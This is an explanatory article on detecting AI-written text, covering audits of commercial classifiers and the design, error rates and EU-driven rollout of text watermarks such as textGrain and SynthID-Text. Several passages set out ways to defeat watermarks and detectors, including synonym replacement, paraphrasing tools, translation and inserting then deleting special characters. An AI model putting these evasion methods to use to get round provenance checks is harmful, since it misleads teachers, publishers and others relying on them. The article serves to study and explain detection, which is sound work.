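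These results also help explain what went wrong in 2023. The TV between two sources is at least the gap between a detector's true and false positive rates. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts with a 5% false positive rate, so the TV for those texts was about 0.95 or more. OpenAI's 2023 classifier had a gap of only 17 percentage points on its challenge set. The comparison is loose because that set was deliberately hard and contained different texts, but it suggests that ChatGPT's writing had plenty of detectable traits and that OpenAI's tool missed many of them.

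RAID also gave reason for caution about every detector it tested. Changing how a model picks its words lowered accuracy by up to 38 points, and most detectors caught far less AI-written text when the researchers allowed fewer false positives.

### Audits of newer detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors: Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each. The table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate (the share of AI texts missed). The ranges cover variation across genres and models.

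| Passages | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long: novels and résumés, roughly 800 to 1,000 words | 0% / 0% | 0.1–0.3% / 0–0.6% | 0–0.5% / 0–3.2% |
| Medium: news and blogs, about 460 words for news | 0–0.1% / 0–1% | 0–0.3% / 0–2.1% | 0.5–1% / 0–4.5% |
| Short: product and restaurant reviews, about 80 words for products | 0.5–0.8% / 0–2% | 1.7–2.2% / 0–4.5% | 1–2.4% / 0.5–7% |

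On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-written, and almost no other human writing. GPTZero missed many more AI texts than Pangram at that length, and OriginalityAI returned no score for some of them.

The table makes all three products look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each genre using the same passages on which they measured the errors. Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and an ordinary user wouldn't know to switch between them. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed 1.3 to 2.7% of AI ones, depending on the model. OriginalityAI missed between 3% and 37%.

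GPTZero objects that the study used the wrong field of its output. In GPTZero's own rerun, its detector scored 99.5% accuracy, Pangram 99.1% and Originality 85%, but those are a vendor's figures. Oddly, the study also found that a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output flagged 95% of human passages at a cut-off of 0.5. In the 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged only two of 18. A difference this large may be partly due to how the researchers read the scores.

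Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the same three products in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had only a short, ordinary prompt, no detector missed more than two of 297 passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction.

Larger samples support the low false positive rates, at least for Pangram. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), and two of 20,100 web pages from the control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Desai and colleagues tested version 4.1 on texts from 24 public datasets. It flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught about 97% of the fully AI-written ones. That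 result would be unlikely if the underlying false positive rate for similar texts were much above 0.03%. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs, though the other audits also found low false positive rates.

In August 2019 OpenAI said a deployed detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Pangram now appears to meet that standard for false positives on ordinary English text, but it does not meet it for missed AI texts.

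Specialized detectors may no longer be necessary. Given only a written instruction, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the AI texts in the datasets and flagged only one of the 9,687 human texts. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had been right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time on a smaller sample. General-purpose models can also quote the passages behind their verdict, which would give an accused writer something specific to answer. But their reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. When it used that argument on AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

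### What the newer detectors do differently

Pangram, like OpenAI in 2023, trains its classifier on pairs of human and AI texts on the same subject. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes an additional step called hard negative mining. The developers find texts that the classifier mislabels, have language models write new examples based on them, and retrain it. This concentrates training on the human texts that most resemble AI writing, because the classifier learns little from easy examples after the first few.

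Better separation between human and AI text also lets a detector use a strict cut-off without missing too much AI text, which OpenAI's classifier couldn't do in 2023. Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate at 0.01%, which allows no false positives in a sample of their size, and Pangram still missed only around 1% of texts from most of the models. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much worse under that cap but improved when the researchers raised it to 1%.

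The lowest error rates come from Pangram itself. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one error in about 24,000 human-written documents, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the next version missed about 3% of fully AI-written texts, nearly ten times the rate Pangram reported for version 4.

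### Imitation, rewording and other languages

Detection gets harder when a model is asked to imitate a particular author. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the AI passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. This fits the theory, since imitation makes the machine's text more similar to the human text it is compared with.

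Results conflict on how well detectors catch AI text that software has reworded to disguise it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all long passages reworded by one such tool, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been disguised this way. A detector's resistance to one such tool is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to others.

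Accuracy in English doesn't carry over to other languages. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the non-English AI texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors, including OpenAI's RoBERTa model, on Kazakh and found them useless at a 1% false positive rate. One of them flagged 81% of human passages as AI-written. When Pangram announced version 3.3, it acknowledged slightly more false positives on human writing put through Google Translate, which matters for people who draft in their first language and then translate.

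### Text that people and AI write together

All these error rates are for texts with one author. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested what happens when an AI rewords a person's text, using 1,800 human texts and four small open models. With cut-offs set for 1% false positives, the two best detectors caught 91% and 94% of texts that the AI had written from scratch, but only 31% and 15% of the human texts it had reworded. When a model reworded its own text, detection stayed at about 80%, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop. Some of the features these detectors respond to seem to survive from the original draft.

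The commercial detectors flag such text more often, but whether they should is debatable. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that Pangram labeled 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts "fully human-written", depending on the field, and counts these as misses. The rate also varied strongly with the version of the model used to rewrite them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of lightly edited human abstracts, and treats those flags as a risk of false accusation. The two sets of results are fairly similar, but the first study faults Pangram for flagging too few AI-edited texts and the second for flagging too many.

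Benchmarks and detectors also differ on how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. In the data that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that has passed through a language model counts as AI prose, even though the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts. Claude Fable 5.2, their best model on a smaller sample, correctly identified 81% of these texts and 97% of fully AI-written ones.

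Pangram has tried to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how much AI edited a text. To train its detector, it had AI edit human texts using 303 different instructions, such as making a text more descriptive, and labeled each result by the amount of AI editing. This is hard because AI editing leaves no consistent style, as *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found. Intermediate labels also lead to more mistakes. On college application essays from before ChatGPT, the detectors in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had very low false positive rates for the label "AI", but the rates rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" as a flag.

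Schools often want to know how much of an essay came from AI. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin. The results suggested that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use. A school that allows light editing but forbids handing in a chatbot's essay could therefore suspect students who followed the rules and miss some who broke them.

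## What did OpenAI turn to instead, and does it work better?

When OpenAI released the classifier in January 2023, it already had another way to recognize its models' writing, a text watermark. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who co-wrote the classifier's announcement, had joined the company on leave in 2022. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he recalls devising the watermark soon after he arrived, before ChatGPT came out. He described his work at OpenAI publicly in November 2022, in a talk he posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

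### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model normally uses a random number to choose each token. Aaronson's scheme uses pseudorandom numbers instead, which look random but which anyone with the secret key can recompute. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), gives the formulas. A function takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The model then picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability.

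Take the earlier sentence, "She poured the tea into the", and suppose the key gives these numbers:

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| pot | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| sink | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

The model writes "mug". "Sink" has the highest r, but the exponent puts unlikely tokens at a disadvantage, and "sink" would have needed an r above 0.98 to win. Across many contexts, each token's share of wins exactly matches its probability, so "sink" still wins one time in twenty. The watermark therefore doesn't make odd words more likely.

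The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. It recomputes r for every token and adds up −ln(1−r). A token with an r of 0.5 adds 0.69, and the "mug" above adds 2.30. If the text is unmarked, its words are unrelated to the key, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score per token is 1. Marked text scores higher because the model favored tokens with a high r.

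### Why predictable text is hard to mark

An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores 200 on average, and chance typically moves the score up or down by about 14. Only 1% of such texts score above about 234, so a detector with its threshold there has a false positive rate of 1%.

Now suppose the model wrote the text, and at every step two tokens were equally likely. The model always took the one with the higher r, which raises the average score per token from 1 to 1.5. The total score averages 300, and the detector almost never misses the text.

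Most writing gives the model less choice than that. Suppose only one token in five is an even choice and the model has no alternative for the rest. A token with a probability of 1 is chosen whatever its r is, so it scores 1 on average, as in unmarked text. The total then averages 160 + 60 = 220, which is below the threshold, and the detector catches only about one such text in six. It would need about 1,600 tokens to catch 95% of them, compared with about 75 when every token is an even choice.

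Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is zero when only one token is possible and one bit when two are equally likely. Low entropy is a problem for every watermark of this kind. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long et al., 2025) singles out computer code as a hard case, since much of it has to be exact. OpenAI's 2023 classifier had a similar limit, as it could not distinguish a list of prime numbers written by AI from one written by a person.

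The scheme still has a major advantage over a classifier because its false positive rate can be calculated instead of estimated from a sample of human writing. The calculation is the same for a novelist and for someone writing in a second language, because a small vocabulary doesn't make a person's words match the key. The calculation assumes that the detector counts repeated phrases only once, as Sander and colleagues note, and that the writer hasn't copied from marked text.

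### Why OpenAI held it back

In July 2023, OpenAI and other AI companies promised the White House that they would use watermarks or other provenance signals for AI-generated audio and visual content. The promise did not cover text, so OpenAI could leave ChatGPT's writing unmarked without breaking it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark ready to use and had argued internally for about two years over whether to release it. According to company documents that the Journal cited, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is plausible for long, unedited prose, because the detector rarely misses a 200-token passage when the model's options for each token were about equally likely. But the same method could miss most passages of more predictable writing.

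The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by a margin of four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not.

OpenAI gave different reasons that month in an update to its 2024 post "Understanding the source of what we see and hear online". It said its watermark was accurate and withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but was easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between words, then delete those characters. This works because r depends on the preceding tokens, and after the deletion the detector computes it from different tokens than ChatGPT used. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help write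 in a second language.

People can evade a watermark, but that doesn't explain the delay very well, because they could also evade the 2023 classifier by editing, and OpenAI released it anyway. A watermark would have caught people who pasted ChatGPT's answers unchanged, with far fewer false accusations. The concern about second-language writers is more serious, because even a correct detection can do harm if a school treats any use of AI as cheating. The survey of users probably mattered as well. If only one company marks its text, it alone loses business, because anyone who wants unmarked text can go to a competitor. A rule that binds all the large companies removes much of that problem.

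### The European rule

The European Union adopted such a rule in its AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that they are artificial. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older models.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens at random and uses keyed numbers to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Anthropic traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal.

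OpenAI followed on October 5 with a watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents it as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations". ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were to start marking text for eligible EU users on all plans "over the coming weeks". Businesses using OpenAI's programming interface (API) could turn the watermark on from the first day, anywhere in the world. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which API models were included or what made ChatGPT text eligible.

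It is unclear how far OpenAI has rolled out textGrain. Sander and colleagues list it among the watermarks in use, but on November 6 TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's site, still described it as "EU-first, rolling out". Outsiders can't check by testing ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI controls access to the detector.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI has not made its textGrain watermark a global default, so an essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Texas carries no watermark.

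### An entropy budget

In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time, which matters in a product. TextGrain avoids this because its key influences the choice of each token without fully determining it.

Li Xiang, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and first author of the textGrain paper, explained the idea with an example in a China Science Daily interview, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose a model completing "The weather today is very" gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Each word's probability still averages 50% across all keys, but any single key makes one word more likely, and a detector with that key can pick up the tendency over many words.

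The lean makes the model's choice less random. An even choice between two options has one bit of entropy, while a choice between 70% and 30% has about 0.88 bits, so the key has removed 12% of the entropy at that step. Aaronson's scheme removes all of it. TextGrain's entropy budget limits this percentage, and OpenAI sets the limit in advance. A larger budget makes the text easier to detect but repeated answers more alike. Sander and colleagues show that no watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes, so the trade-off can't be avoided altogether.

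In practice the model chooses among thousands of tokens. TextGrain uses the key to sort the vocabulary into groups and to fill a table with random-looking numbers. The table has one row for each group and a fixed number of columns. TextGrain selects a column, shifts probability toward the groups with high numbers in that column until it reaches the budget, and draws the token at random from the adjusted probabilities. The detector adds up scores much as Aaronson's does.

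OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality when it ran its Astra model on standard benchmarks with the watermark on. Li cautioned that settings tuned for English can't simply carry over to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and in how predictable they are. The same may be true of the many languages EU residents use with ChatGPT.

### How often the detector finds the mark

OpenAI set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Detection rates were "substantially lower" in subjects that leave less choice of words, such as mathematics.

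If 20 students in a class of 100 handed in unedited, watermarked ChatGPT essays of 400 tokens, the watermark detector would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about one of the other 80 students. About 4% of its flags would be false, compared with 58% for the 2023 classifier, based on that classifier's published error rates.

Editing quickly wipes out this advantage. In a test on 400-token passages, OpenAI's detector caught 92% of them unedited, 66% after software replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after it replaced 25%. If the 20 students all replaced 25% of their words this way, the detector would catch three or four of them.

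The drop is so steep because replacing a word removes that word's signal and also changes the numbers the detector computes for the tokens after it. If the detector looked back three tokens, a token would keep its signal only if it and the three before it were all unchanged. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random would leave about 66% of the signal, and replacing 25% would leave about 32%.

Outside tests have given similar results for unedited text. Sander and colleagues applied textGrain to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and had the model answer general-knowledge questions. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 89% of the 200-token answers. SynthID-Text also reached 89% when they adjusted it to give equally varied answers. That fits OpenAI's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried, though here it only matched. Sander and colleagues were presenting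 a competing watermark, which scored 91%, a difference within the margin of error.

They found a larger difference with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all at once and replaces those it rejects. The replacements can lose the watermark, and textGrain's detection rate fell to 67%. A method from the textGrain paper brought it back to 84% but made generation less efficient, with about 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting. Meta's watermark reached 89% without that loss of efficiency.

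Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared textGrain with Aaronson's scheme mathematically. They considered texts that get longer while their signal gets weaker, either because people have edited more of the words or because the model had less choice. Let n be the number of tokens. The share that still carries the mark shrinks as n^(−a), and the chance that the model picks anything but its most likely token shrinks as n^(−b). They proved that a detector can succeed in the long run under these conditions:

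- Aaronson's scheme: 2a + b < 1
- textGrain: 2a + 2b < 1

The second condition is stricter whenever b is above zero. In unedited text, where a is zero, Aaronson's scheme allows any b below 1, but textGrain requires b below 1/2. This means the number of less likely tokens must grow faster than the square root of the text's length for textGrain, while growth as any positive power of the length is enough for Aaronson's scheme. So in some very predictable texts, Aaronson's watermark is detectable but no detector can find textGrain's.

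Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that textGrain is undetectable in some cases because its table has a fixed number of columns, not because of its entropy budget. Their toy watermark removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in those cases. More columns would help but would require more computation for every token. The proof is about the limit of very long texts, so it can't be used to predict how many ordinary ChatGPT answers the detector will miss.

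Whether watermarks work better than classifiers depends on the classifier. TextGrain is clearly better than OpenAI's 2023 tool on unedited text. But the best classifiers of 2025 and 2026 have a false positive rate well below 1% and miss fewer long, unedited passages than textGrain does. They also work on text from companies that don't use watermarks. The watermark's advantages are that its false positive rate doesn't depend on the writer's style and that it provides evidence independent of what a classifier measures. Li sees combining the two kinds of signal as one way forward.

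### Who may use the detector

OpenAI limits the textGrain detector to researchers and expert organizations that it approves case by case. It cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason for the restriction. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom could apply, but a teacher can't simply paste in an essay. The detector reports whether it found an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation.

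Another reason Li gave was that people with unlimited access could keep rewording a text until the watermark disappeared. OpenAI had accepted that risk with its GPT-2 detector, but the case for secrecy is stronger now because outsiders can't build their own textGrain detector without the key. OpenAI plans to open-source the algorithm, which would let researchers study the method on other models while the key stays secret.

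One drawback of secrecy is that far fewer outsiders can look for faults in textGrain than could in the 2023 classifier. Restricting access also fits poorly with the law's purpose. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May assessed marking techniques partly by how easily people can verify a mark and whether one detector could work across providers. Today each company's detector recognizes only that company's key. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but on November 20 Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for Claude's mark.

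### Why images are easier

OpenAI is much more open about images. In 2024 it began attaching signed provenance metadata to pictures from its DALL·E 3 model, following the C2PA industry standard. Software can check the signature to see who issued the metadata. But OpenAI acknowledges that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove the metadata, so in May 2026 it added SynthID's watermark, which is part of the picture itself and can survive when the metadata is gone. Anyone can check an image or an audio file with OpenAI's public verification tool.

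Metadata is less useful for text because people rarely pass text on as a file. The metadata is stored in the file alongside the words, so someone who copies a paragraph from a chat window into an essay copies only the words. A watermark is in the choice of words, so it is copied too. Unlike a watermark, though, metadata can survive a complete rewrite, as long as the text stays in the same file. OpenAI said in its 2024 post that it was exploring signed metadata for text, which would have the advantage that a valid signature produces no false positives.

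### What a detected watermark means

A positive result from OpenAI's detector is evidence that an OpenAI model produced at least some of the words, but a negative result doesn't mean a person wrote the text. The writer may have used another company's product, an unmarked model or a ChatGPT account outside the EU, or may have changed enough words to hide the mark.

The detector also can't measure how much of the work a person did. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the grammar, the mark may be too faint to find because nearly all the words are still the writer's. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even though all the ideas came from a person.

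A school that bans essays written by chatbots but lets students use chatbots to translate could therefore get the same positive result for a student who broke the rule and one who followed it. To tell them apart, a teacher would need other evidence, such as drafts, notes or a conversation with the student.
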